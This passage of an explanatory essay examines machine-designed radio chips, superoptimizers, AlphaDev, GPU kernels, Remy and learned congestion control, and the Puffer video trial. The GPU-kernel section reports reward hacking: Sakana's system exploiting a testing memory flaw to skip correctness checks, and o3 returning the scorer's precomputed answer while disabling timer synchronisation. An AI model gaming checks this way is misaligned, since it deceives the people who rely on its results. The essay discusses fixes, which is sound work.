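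Tower Semiconductor, a commercial manufacturer, made the chips using its standard process. They include power amplifiers that were more than 30 per cent efficient at car-radar frequencies. According to Gruet, the method shortens the design cycle from between six months and a year to two weeks or less. Gruet also says the chips perform better than earlier single-layer ones and are much smaller, largely because they use several layers. Part of that advantage comes from using seven layers instead of one, and human designers can use several layers too.

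### Whether people can understand the tile patterns

The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet that he can't yet explain why his student's designs are better than his own.

Both men describe what people understand now, and a paper Sengupta co-wrote suggests this could change. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write that how these structures work "has received little study". They mention measurements of one tiled filter whose currents formed patterns like those in familiar components. So the structures may be opaque partly because few people have tried to explain them.

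Zhou and Sengupta gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 text maps of 22 layouts, with no calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each as an equivalent circuit, an arrangement of ordinary components that should behave the same way. It traced the main connections correctly in every layout. For eight layouts designed by a genetic algorithm, its predictions had an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard value at every frequency. Its predicted curves had roughly the right shape, but their features were about 16 per cent too low in frequency. Its estimate of the frequency each layout was meant for was within 15 per cent for only three of the eight. An engineer could use such a description as a starting point but could not rely on it to predict how the structure would behave.

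The model did better at repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven layouts in which the genetic algorithm had missed its target. It could change at most 12 of the 324 tiles and use five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met the specification. In one layout, the model identified a block of metal attached only to the ground connection. By changing two tiles, it disconnected the block from ground and joined it to the signal path. The share of power lost fell from about 17 per cent to 10, close to the 9 per cent that the model had predicted.

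Zhou and Sengupta note that they didn't test whether random or automated edits would have done as well with the same number of simulations. But the model's first edit improved every layout, before it had received simulation results for any of its changes. That is hard to explain unless its descriptions captured something real about how the structures work. The repairs also show that a search doesn't always find the best available design. In one case, the genetic algorithm had missed a better design that differed by only two tiles.

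### Dropped rules or faster search

When a free search beats a human design, part of the gain may come from searching harder and part from dropping the rules. As with the tuned traffic-light rules, a third design, found by an equally thorough search within the rules, would separate the two:

total gain = (searched legible design − human design) + (free design − searched legible design)

The first bracket is the gain from searching, and the second is the gain from dropping the rules. Only the second counts as performance lost by requiring legibility. For ST5 the total gain is 93 − 38 = 55 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that a helix tuned by the same algorithm had reached 70 per cent. Then 32 of the 55 points would come from searching and 23 from the unusual shape, and that loss, relative to the helix, would be 23 ÷ 70, or about 33 per cent, instead of 55 ÷ 38, or about 145 per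 cent. If tuning had left the helix at 40 per cent, nearly all of the gain would have come from the shape. The ST5 comparison isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

Thompson's circuit is different because the purpose of the experiment was to drop the rules. The search tested about 250,000 circuits over more than two weeks, a long time for a task that an engineer would find easy with a clock. Letting the cells behave in ways that digital designers forbid probably accounts for whatever silicon the circuit saved. It also caused some of the fragility, because without a clock the circuit could measure time only by the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

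Most of the time saved in designing the radio chips probably comes from automation, which engineers could use without accepting strange layouts. It is less clear why the chips perform better. If the best patterns of tiles do things that no arrangement of ordinary components can do, some of the improvement must come from the greater design freedom. However, *MIM Capacitor-Assisted Inverse Design of Nonintuitive Amplifiers* reports that performance improves further when the search can also place ordinary capacitors inside the tiled layouts.

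A program from the Princeton group could help settle the question. *AI-Enabled End-to-End Design in RFICs with Controllable Architectural Style* (Zhou, Karahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the program, which designs low-noise amplifiers, circuits that strengthen faint incoming signals, and lets the user choose a style anywhere from "classical" to "non-intuitive". Engineers could give it one specification, run it in both styles with the same number of simulations, and have the resulting chips made in the same batch. They would also need a prediction test, like the one for the handcrafted chess evaluation, to check that the classical chips were legible. The USC group could run a similar test by tuning the dimensions of its starting spiral as thoroughly as possible before letting its program change any metal.

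Such a test would have to count size as well as performance. Chenna told Gruet that chip area costs between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimetre. At those prices, a classical amplifier that performed just as well but took up an extra half square millimetre would add between $2,500 and $100,000 to the cost.

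## Compilers and superoptimizers: whether checking can replace understanding

A radio engineer who can't explain a pattern of metal tiles has to simulate or build it to find out what it does. Programmers are often better placed, because when a search proposes faster code, they usually have a slower version they already trust and can check whether the two always give the same output. The case for relying on proof instead of understanding should therefore be strongest for code.

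### What a compiler leaves undone

A compiler translates a program from a language that people can read, such as C++, into the simple instructions that a processor carries out. It also applies rules, written by its developers, that are meant to make the program faster. One rule replaces multiplication by eight with a shift of three binary places, which is faster. Another deletes calculations whose results are never used. An engineer can explain each rule and why it leaves the program's results unchanged.

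These rules still miss some of the fastest code. As Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) explain in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, a compiler separately solves problems whose best answers depend on one another, such as which instructions to use and which values to keep in registers, the processor's few fastest storage slots. Its rules also change the program in small steps that each keep it correct, and sometimes no series of such steps leads to the best version.

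### Massalin's superoptimizer

Henry Massalin of Columbia University took a more direct approach in *Superoptimizer* (1987). A superoptimizer takes a short piece of machine code and looks for the shortest program that computes the same thing. Massalin's version tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on until it found a match.

One of the superoptimizer's targets was the signum function, which gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Most programmers would write it with branches, instructions that jump to different parts of the program depending on a comparison. Branches can be slow because a modern processor predicts which way each one will go and discards work when the prediction is wrong. On the Motorola 68020 processor, a standard compiler needed nine instructions for the function, and clever programmers could write it in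 six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no branches.

Three are enough on the Intel 8086. In the version that Cox (2008) gives in his own article called *Superoptimizer*, the number starts in a 16-bit register called ax, and the answer ends up in another called dx:

1. **cwd** fills dx with copies of ax's sign bit. This makes dx −1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise.
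2. **neg ax** reverses the sign of ax. The program never uses the result, but the instruction also sets the carry flag, a single bit that some additions take into account. The flag becomes 0 if ax was zero and 1 if it was anything else.
3. **adc dx, dx** adds dx to itself, then adds the carry flag.

| Number in ax | dx after step 1 | Carry flag after step 2 | dx after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
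| −7 | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Every one of the 65,536 possible inputs behaves like one of these three rows, so the table amounts to a proof. It also lets a programmer understand the code within minutes, though the code looks baffling at first, so a programmer who insists on understanding it loses nothing.

During the search, Massalin ran each candidate program on a few inputs instead of proving it correct. This tested 50,000 programs a second, compared with about 40 for a full logical comparison. For signum, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminated most wrong programs immediately. Massalin then read the programs that passed and had yet to find a wrong one.

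That method works only for very short programs. If each position could hold any of 100 instructions, testing every four-instruction program at that speed would take about half an hour, but testing every six-instruction program would take more than seven months. Massalin reached 12 instructions in several hours by restricting the instructions and skipping sequences known to be wasteful. Massalin thought the superoptimizer was most useful for improving small sections of a program while a person kept the overall logic easy to maintain. Programmers could also learn reusable tricks from its output. For example, the pair of instructions that extracts a number's sign in the Motorola version of signum also appeared in the program for absolute values.

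### Random search with a proof at the end

Schkufza and colleagues gave up on trying every program. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a piece of code, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one, and gives each version a cost:

cost = penalty for wrong output + penalty for slowness

STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. To help it escape dead ends, it sometimes accepts a change that raises the cost, but it does so less often when the increase is larger.

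A theorem prover could compare fewer than 100 pairs of programs a second, too few for a random search. STOKE therefore ran candidates on 32 test inputs and counted the wrong bits in their output, at almost 500,000 tests a second. It sent a candidate to the prover only if the candidate passed every test. If the prover found an input on which the candidate differed from the original program, STOKE added that input to its tests.

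The prover can catch errors that tests would almost certainly miss, because it covers all possible inputs at once. Suppose a faulty program takes one 32-bit number and gives the wrong answer for only one of the 4.3 billion possible values. Thirty-two random tests would have about one chance in 134 million of finding the error.

STOKE's best-known result is for Montgomery multiplication, a calculation used in cryptography. The compiler gcc, at its highest optimisation setting, used four multiplications. STOKE found a way to use a single wider one, which made the code 1.6 times as fast. But STOKE's version was only slightly faster than the assembly code that experts had already written by hand in the cryptography library OpenSSL, and an engineer can explain the improvement in a sentence. The factor of 1.6 therefore mostly measures the speed programmers lose by relying on a compiler, rather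 than by requiring code that people can understand.

Sometimes the search even made code easier to understand. One test program turned a into b, b into c and c into a, using an obscure bitwise trick that suits processors lacking certain instructions. The compiler translated the trick literally, but STOKE replaced it with the obvious method of checking the current value and picking the next one.

STOKE could handle only code without loops. On a program that doubled every number in a list, its result was slower than gcc's because it could improve only the inside of the loop. It also failed to build from scratch a program that rounds a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer has a single binary 1, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right, and its good score gives the search no useful direction.

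Even with a proof, it helps to have someone read the code. Schkufza and colleagues, for example, print a routine that multiplies four numbers by a constant and adds four others. The C source declares the numbers as 32-bit integers, but the machine code uses instructions that treat each number as two separate 16-bit halves. As printed, it would multiply 300 by 300 and get 24,464 instead of 90,000. Random 32-bit tests would have exposed this at once, so the listing may be a misprint, or STOKE may have worked with a narrower range of inputs. A reader who knows the instructions can notice the mismatch from the listing alone.

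### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Sorting routines usually break a long list into short ones, then repeatedly call small routines that sort three, four or five items. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind program that uses reinforcement learning to look for faster versions of these small routines. AlphaDev builds a routine one instruction at a time and earns a reward for correct output and for speed. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023), a C library author, describes it as deep learning applied to superoptimization.

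For three items, AlphaDev used 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. The standard method begins by putting two of the items, B and C, in order. Its remaining steps then find the smallest of all three:

smallest = min(A, B, C)

Because B is already no larger than C, the comparison with C is unnecessary:

smallest = min(A, B)

If A is 5, B is 2 and C is 7, both formulas give 2, and leaving C out saves an instruction. For lists of exactly five items, AlphaDev saved four instructions out of 46, and for four items it saved none. For lists of up to five items, its shortest routine had 63 instructions, compared with 115 in the human benchmark, but its fastest routine took only about 6 per cent less time than the benchmark.

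Testing can prove that routines like these are correct. A routine that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way whenever their order is the same. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541, so a computer can try them all. The same paper describes a much less complete check. AlphaDev found a routine for decoding integers that was about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values, and the researchers tested it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. Those tests couldn't rule out an error on some other input.

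Google DeepMind's engineers translated the sorting routines from machine code into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a standard library that several million people use. The library's developers accepted them, making the first change to those routines in over a decade. For sorting five items, the engineers chose a 43-instruction version over the shortest, which had 42, because the longer one produced faster C++. Translation also brought the improvement to ARM processors, which can't run the original Intel-style instructions. Understanding the routines therefore made them more useful. The library's source code now includes a comment that the trick relies on two of the items already being in order.

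The new routines were up to 70 per cent faster on lists of five items, but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000, because sorting a long list involves much other work. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) found that using AlphaDev's routines for three to eight items made quicksort, a common sorting method, about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000, and that this advantage also shrank as lists grew.

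Part of the 70 per cent came from avoiding branches, which human-designed sorting methods could already do, so the old library code was a weak baseline. AlphaDev's learning wasn't essential for the short routines. When Mankowitz and colleagues started a random search like STOKE's from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five items.

The strongest criticism came from the programmer Cassio Neri. Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported a proof, by trying every possibility, that no routine for sorting three items could have fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented a routine with 14 instructions and a loop, and another with 15 instructions and no branches. Neri used processor instructions that the DeepMind team had not considered, so their proof probably held only for the instructions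 they had included.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine that compilers turned into 18 instructions. It was one instruction longer than AlphaDev's but ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the compiler and processor. He thought somebody had very likely written the same routine before. In those tests, any C++ programmer could read the fastest routine, so requiring readable code did not reduce speed.

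### Letting the search choose only the speed

Engineers can also arrange a program so that an opaque component can make it slower but can't make its answers wrong. Halide, an image-processing language, does this by separating a calculation from its schedule. The calculation might define each pixel in a blurred image as the average of its neighbours. The schedule specifies whether to process the image in rows or blocks, which results to store and how to divide the work among processor cores. The compiler makes sure every permitted schedule gives the same image.

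An autotuner searches for a good schedule by trying many, or by predicting how fast they would run. *Halide* (Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2013) reports image-processing programs up to five times as fast as versions that experts had tuned by hand over weeks or months. Part of that gain came from Halide itself, which made complicated schedules easy to try. *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) compares automatic and expert schedules within Halide, and its autotuner was the first to beat the experts significantly on average. An engineer can read the choices in a schedule, but may not be able to say why blocks of 48 pixels are faster than blocks of 64.

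TVM applies a similar idea to neural networks. Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *TVM* that it ran them 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as existing systems built on hand-optimised libraries. TVM could also merge steps that those libraries handled separately, so tuning accounts for only part of the gain. Several large companies were using TVM in production by then. Google and Adobe use Halide in their products, but not necessarily its autotuners, because developers can write Halide schedules by hand.

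MLGO puts neural networks inside LLVM, one of the most widely used compiler systems. One of them decides when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. Inlining can speed up a program, but it can also make the program larger. LLVM's handwritten rule estimates the drawbacks of inlining and compares them with a threshold. The network makes this decision instead, and the program gives the same results whether or not the network inlines the function.

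*MLGO* (Trofin and colleagues, 2021) reports programs up to 7 per cent smaller than those from LLVM's own setting for small programs. Google later put the network into production for its Fuchsia operating system, where it shrank C++ code by 6.3 per cent. Another network, which decides what to keep in registers, let large data-centre programs handle 0.3 to 1.5 per cent more queries a second. A fair test of what is lost by using handwritten rules would tune the rules' thresholds on the same programs that trained the networks. That might narrow the gap, which is already modest. A bad decision by either network only makes a program larger or slower.

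### GPU kernels and faulty speed-ups

A GPU kernel is a short program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. Small improvements can save a lot of money because AI companies run the same kernels constantly. Language models now help write them. The graphics processor maker AMD (2026) lists AI agents that help write GPU code, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as part of its joint work with OpenAI.

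Kernels are harder to check than sorting routines. They usually work with rounded numbers, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A correct kernel's output may therefore differ slightly from the trusted version's. Testers usually run both versions on random inputs and accept small differences.

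An error tolerance can let a useless kernel pass a test. Suppose every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the test allows errors of up to 0.01. A kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything will pass, and it will be extremely fast. STOKE's search ran into a similar problem with the program that always returned zero, but a prover checked the search's results before they reached the user.

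In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated system for writing kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. Within days, outside programmers found serious errors. One kernel listed as 150 times as fast was actually about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The memory given to a kernel could still hold the trusted program's answer, so the kernel could pass by leaving that answer in place.

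In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes a similar case involving OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. The code also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the measured time was meaningless.

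Testers can fix these particular flaws by clearing the memory, calculating the trusted answer in a separate program and timing the kernel from outside. They can also read the code. An engineer who asked how a kernel had become 150 times as fast would have had a good chance of noticing that it did almost no work. Understanding is more valuable here than for a sorting routine with 13 possible cases.

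Stronger checks exist for some kernels. Mirage, a superoptimizer for GPU programs that Wu and colleagues described in 2024, tests candidates using whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding. For the operations it supports, a theorem limits the probability that a wrong program will pass, and running more tests can make that probability very small. Engineers still have to check separately that rounding errors stay acceptable.

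### Rewritten circuits at OpenAI and AMD

Chip designers have relied on equivalence checks for decades, because they can't correct a circuit after manufacturing it. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits for its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and for AMD. Zheng (2026) reported in the Chinese trade press, in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, that the models rewrote the code that describes the circuits. Synopsys software then checked whether each rewritten block behaved like the original, and estimated its power use, speed and area.

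One multiplier in Jalapeño became about 15 per cent smaller and took one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI's team estimates that the changes reduced the logic area of the vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, by about 13 per cent and that of the matrix unit by about 10 per cent. The models started from circuits that engineers had refined for years in AMD's leading graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by as much as 14 per cent. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing.

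If a new multiplier always gives the same product as the old one but finishes a cycle earlier, engineers still have to check that the rest of the chip collects the answer at the right time. Zheng gives the example of a circuit that loses one of its internal storage stages. It may work while data flows steadily, then overwrite a result when the next circuit pauses and new data arrives. A test that never includes a pause would miss the error. Sequential equivalence checking is designed to catch such problems by comparing two circuits over every permitted series of inputs, starting from a reset.

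Zheng reports that OpenAI has not said which equivalence checks it used, so outsiders can't judge how complete those checks were. Outsiders also can't tell whether the new circuits are hard to understand. The models wrote in SystemVerilog, which hardware engineers read every day, and AMD's engineers may understand the changes well. The case shows that a major chipmaker will accept machine-written changes after its usual checks, but not that it would accept changes its engineers couldn't explain.

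OpenAI also tested its models on two small, publicly available processors. The models generally scored higher when designing a processor from a written specification than when modifying the existing one. Zheng points out that the specification could leave out features of the original, such as its performance counters, and that a new design could take up to 16 times the area, so the scores aren't a fair comparison. An equivalence check against the original would have caught the missing features, but it couldn't be used on a task that allowed them to be left out.

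### What the gains are worth across a whole program

Speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as the program uses that part. If the part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

STOKE's Montgomery multiplication was 1.6 times as fast as the compiler's version. With it, a program that spent half its time on that calculation would run 1.23 times as fast, and one that spent 5 per cent of its time on it would run only about 1.02 times as fast. AlphaDev's 1.7 per cent speedup for very long lists would make a program that spends a tenth of its time sorting them less than 0.2 per cent faster.

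Google DeepMind reports that its AlphaEvolve system made an important kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Those figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. Gains from Halide and TVM carry over to total running time much better, because their autotuners can work on a whole image-processing program or neural network.

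The same reasoning applies to chip area. If Jalapeño's vector and matrix units took up 40 per cent of the chip, shrinking them by 10 to 13 per cent would save between 4 and 5 per cent of its total area.

Such small improvements may still matter to a company with enough computers. On 100,000 servers, MLGO's 0.3 to 1.5 per cent improvement would add as much capacity as 300 to 1,500 more servers. A programmer with one laptop would probably never notice the difference if they kept LLVM's handwritten rules.

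## Network and systems software: whether the gain survives new conditions

An equivalence check can show that a sorting routine gives the right answer on every list. Engineers can't check the rules for sharing a network this way, because there is no single correct output to compare with. How well a rule works depends on the speed of the links and on what everyone else is sending, and both keep changing. A rule found in one set of conditions may therefore fail in another, as Thompson's tone circuit began to do a few degrees outside the temperatures in which it had evolved. Network software gives better evidence of how common these failures are, because researchers have tested many machine-found rules outside the conditions in which they were found.

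### How a sender decides its rate

Computers send data over the internet in packets, typically of up to 1,500 bytes, and the receiver sends back acknowledgements. The sender limits how many packets it can have on the way without an acknowledgement. This limit, the congestion window, sets its speed:

sending rate = window ÷ round-trip time

With a window of 100 packets and a round trip of a tenth of a second, a computer sends 1,000 packets a second, or about 12 megabits per second. If the senders on a link together exceed its capacity, packets queue at the router and delays rise. Once the queue is full, the router throws packets away. Congestion control means choosing the window without knowing the link's speed or how many other computers are using it.

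The most widely used rule is Cubic, the default in Linux. When a packet goes missing, Cubic cuts the window by 30 per cent and then raises it along a curve:

window = 0.4 × (t − K)³ + W

W is the window at the time of the loss, t is the number of seconds since then, and K is the time the curve takes to return to W. After a loss at 100 packets, the window drops to 70, climbs to 96 in about two seconds, then levels off and reaches 100 after 4.2 seconds. If no more packets are lost, it then rises faster and faster to test for spare capacity. An engineer can explain each part of the curve and can also see its main fault, which is that Cubic keeps filling the queue until it overflows, delaying everyone on the link.

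Predicting what many Cubic senders will do together is much harder. In MIT News' *A faster internet designed by computers*, the MIT computer scientist Hari Balakrishnan suggests that human designers can reason about only one or two connections at once.

### Remy's table of rules

Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), in *TCP ex Machina*, left the design to a program called Remy. They specified a range of networks, a pattern of traffic and a score, and Remy searched for rules that every sender would follow. A sender using these rules remembers three numbers, which it updates with each acknowledgement:

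- a running average of the time between acknowledgements
- a running average of the time between the moments when the acknowledged packets were sent
- the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest one so far

The third number is close to 1 when the queue is empty and 2 when queueing has doubled the round trip. Winstein and Balakrishnan left out packet loss so that random losses on a wireless link wouldn't slow the sender down.

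Each rule covers a range of values for all three numbers and gives three outputs: a multiplier m, an increment b and a minimum gap between packets. The sender then changes its window:

new window = m × old window + b

As an invented example, a rule might apply when acknowledgements arrive 2 to 4 milliseconds apart, the packets they acknowledge were sent 2 to 3 milliseconds apart, and the round trip takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as the shortest one. If m is 0.9 and b is 2, a window of 40 packets becomes 0.9 × 40 + 2 = 38.

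Remy starts with a single rule for all situations and improves it in three steps:

1. It simulates the current rules on at least 16 random networks for 100 seconds each and finds the rule that senders use most.
2. It tries about 100 changes to that rule's outputs, giving each change to all the senders at once, and keeps the best. When no change helps, it moves to the next most-used rule.
3. After every four passes through the table, it splits the most-used rule into eight, each covering a smaller range, and adjusts those separately.

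The score for each sender rewards speed and penalises delay:

score = log(throughput) − δ × log(delay)

Doubling the throughput offsets exactly a doubling of the delay when δ is 1, but only a 7 per cent increase in delay when δ is 10. Winstein and Balakrishnan produced three general-purpose tables with different values of δ. Each took a few hours to generate on a large server and contained between 162 and 204 rules.

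### What Remy gained, and how much of it was left

Remy designed these rules for links of 10 to 20 megabits a second, round trips of 100 to 200 milliseconds and at most 16 senders. Winstein and Balakrishnan first simulated eight senders on a 15-megabit link, well within that range. They then simulated four senders with a 50-millisecond round trip, using recordings of Verizon's mobile network, where the speed varied between 0 and 50 megabits a second. The table gives the median results for Remy's rules relative to human-designed ones.

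| Compared with | Throughput, 15-megabit link | Queueing delay, 15-megabit link | Throughput, mobile network | Queueing delay, mobile network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 1.7 times | 3.4 times lower | 1.2 times | 1.7 times lower |
| Compound | 2.1 times | 2.7 times lower | 1.3 times | 1.3 times lower |
| NewReno | 2.6 times | 2.2 times lower | 1.5 times | 1.2 times lower |
| Vegas | 3.1 times | 1.2 times lower | 2.2 times | 2.3 times higher |
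| Cubic with queue management in the router | 1.4 times | 7.8 times lower | 1.3 times | 1.3 times lower |

The share of a gain that survives a change of conditions is easy to calculate:

share left = gain in new conditions ÷ gain in discovery conditions

Remy's throughput gain over Cubic fell from 70 per cent to 20, so about 29 per cent of the gain remained. About 27 per cent of its gain over Compound remained, and 31 per cent of its gain over NewReno. Having four senders instead of eight may explain some of the drop, but Remy's advantage clearly depended a good deal on the conditions it had designed for.

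Even the gains on the 15-megabit link are a doubtful measure of how much requiring legibility reduces performance, because Cubic has to work on nearly any network, while Remy's rules were specialized for particular networks. A fairer comparison would have used a version of Cubic with its constants tuned on the same simulated networks. Winstein and Balakrishnan tried to write better algorithms themselves and failed, which suggests that tuning wouldn't have closed the whole gap.

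Remy's designers wrote of its rules, "We do not yet understand clearly why they work," and called working out the purpose of each one a challenging job in reverse engineering. Anyone can read a single rule, but it is hard to understand how a couple of hundred of them interact when every sender is following them and changing the conditions for the others.

Winstein and Balakrishnan preferred complicated instructions with a clearly stated goal. The older protocols give each computer simple instructions, but the behaviour of the whole network is hard to predict and sometimes unstable. This is a fair reason not to treat Cubic as fully understandable. But they also admitted that only exhaustive testing could show how Remy's rules would handle unexpected inputs.

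A design can also do badly on something its stated goal leaves out. Remy's objective for a simulated data centre counted only throughput. Its rules averaged 175 megabits a second, almost the same as the 179 of DCTCP, a human-designed protocol for data centres. However, the average round trip took 34 milliseconds with Remy's rules and 7.5 with DCTCP, which had help from the router.

### Which wrong assumptions matter

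A year later, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues used Remy to find out which mistaken assumptions about a network harm performance most (*An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, 2014). They designed rules for one simulated network and ran them on another.

Misjudging link speed did little harm if the designers had allowed for a wide range. On links of 22 to 44 megabits a second, rules designed for 1 to 1,000 megabits a second came within 3 per cent of the throughput of rules designed for the narrower range, though their queueing delay was 46 per cent higher. The wide-range rules matched or beat Cubic across their whole range. Simplifying the network's layout also did little harm. On a path with two bottlenecks, rules designed for one had 17 per cent lower throughput than rules designed for two, but still averaged 7.2 times Cubic's throughput.

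Rules designed for a round-trip time of exactly 150 milliseconds did very badly when it was below 50. When Sivaraman and colleagues varied the design value slightly, between 145 and 155 milliseconds, the rules worked well from 1 to 300. This supports Thompson's proposal to score each circuit on several chips at different temperatures, since a little variety during the search can make a design much more robust.

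The rules failed worst when the other senders differed from those assumed in the design. Rules designed for one or two senders produced long queues or repeated packet losses when 100 shared the link. Rules designed on the assumption that every sender would use them gave way to older, more aggressive protocols and got less than their fair share of the link. Sivaraman and colleagues fixed this by including an older protocol in the simulations, which raised throughput against such traffic by 36 per cent, but the queueing delay more than doubled when only Remy's rules were on the link. Designers of a new protocol for the public internet would have to accept the longer delay, because their protocol would share links with Cubic for years.

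Nobody could have worked out these strengths and weaknesses by reading the tables. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that human-designed protocols also rely on assumptions about the network, and that their designers usually can't list those assumptions.

### Learned controllers after Remy

Later researchers replaced the table with a neural network. Aurora, an early example, used reinforcement learning to adjust the sending rate. Its first tests sent a single stream of data down a single path, so they couldn't show how it would share a link. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) left Aurora out of the comparison in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* because their earlier tests had shown that it took nearly all the bandwidth, even when competing with other Aurora senders.

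Researchers tested three newer learned controllers against Cubic and version 3 of BBR, a widely used rule from Google that estimates the link's speed and delay. Orca keeps Cubic running and uses a neural network to correct its window from time to time. Sage learned from recordings of human-designed algorithms. Astraea's training rewarded it for sharing the link fairly. The experiments ran for 404 hours on emulated networks, in which real software sends data over links whose speed and delay the researchers control.

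The learned controllers could generally use all the available bandwidth while keeping delays low, and random packet losses didn't slow them much. They did worse than the human-designed rules when bandwidth and delay kept changing. Astraea shared links fairly when round-trip times were between 10 and 140 milliseconds, as they had been in training, but less fairly from 160 to 200. Its original tests had used a queue that enforces fairness, so some of the fairness they measured came from the queue. Sage became unstable outside its training range. With a medium-sized router queue, one of two identical Orca streams consistently took more than twice as much bandwidth as the other, although Orca's designers had argued that it would be fair.

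BBR also shared a link very unfairly when the router had a large queue. By examining individual runs, Mazilu and colleagues traced this to when the second stream started. If it starts at a particular point in the first stream's cycle, it measures too little bandwidth, leaves its start-up phase early and never catches up. An engineer can fix a fault like that. For Orca, Mazilu and colleagues could describe the pattern of unfairness, but they warned that any explanation of a learned controller's behaviour is only a plausible guess. However, some researchers have since turned learned controllers into readable rules.

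These learned controllers remain research prototypes, while Cubic and BBR are in wide use. Mazilu and colleagues describe the learned approach as being in its early days. The more cautious prototypes use human-designed rules as a safeguard. Orca runs on top of Cubic, and Mutant, which *CCA Reimagined* (2026) describes, monitors the performance of several existing algorithms and switches between them. *CCA Reimagined* also tries language models in different phases of the job, so researchers are still exploring basic designs.

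### The Puffer trial

The best field test concerns a related problem, choosing the quality of streamed video. A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several levels of quality. An algorithm chooses which version to send next. If the file is too large, the viewer's buffer empties and the picture freezes, but a smaller file than necessary gives a worse picture.

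Yan, Ayers and colleagues set up Puffer, a free website that streams six television channels, for *Learning in situ* (2020). Puffer assigned each session to an algorithm at random, and viewers didn't know which one was in use. The main trial lasted about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

The simplest algorithm, BBA, uses only the buffer level. The more seconds of video the viewer has in reserve, the larger the file it will send. Two versions of model predictive control, MPC-HM and RobustMPC-HM, estimate the connection's speed from the last five chunks and plan several chunks ahead. Pensieve is a neural network that makes the whole decision and was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Yan and colleagues' algorithm, Fugu, uses the same planner as MPC-HM, but a neural network trained on Puffer's own recent traffic predicts how long each chunk will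 take to arrive.

| Algorithm | Time frozen | Picture quality (decibels) | Variation in quality (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC-HM | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Pensieve had beaten BBA in its designers' tests. On Puffer, its video froze slightly less often but looked clearly worse, so it kept hardly any of its lead over BBA, a rule that fits in a sentence. To treat Pensieve fairly, Yan and colleagues asked its designers for advice, trained six versions and used the best. They later trained another on recordings of Puffer's traffic, which helped, but it still did significantly worse than BBA. Pensieve had one handicap, because it aimed for a high data rate while the other algorithms received a direct measure of picture quality.

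Fugu's success shows that understandable algorithms lacked a predictor as good as Fugu's. Viewers with Fugu spent about a third less time looking at a frozen picture than those with BBA, a saving of about two seconds per hour of viewing, and the picture was slightly better and much steadier. The comparison with MPC-HM is more informative because it and Fugu share a planner and differ mainly in the predictor, just as the two versions of Stockfish differed only in the evaluation. Changing the predictor cut frozen time by 41 per cent.

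Part of that gain didn't need a neural network. Fugu's predictor also uses detailed connection statistics and outputs a range of likely times instead of a single time, and a readable formula could do both. But when Yan and colleagues replaced the network with a linear formula trained the same way, frozen time rose to 2.5 times Fugu's. The network also seems to have contributed, though a better readable formula might exist.

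The training conditions mattered even more. Yan and colleagues trained another copy of Fugu, with the same design, on an emulated network. When they put it on Puffer, it did far worse than every other algorithm in the trial.

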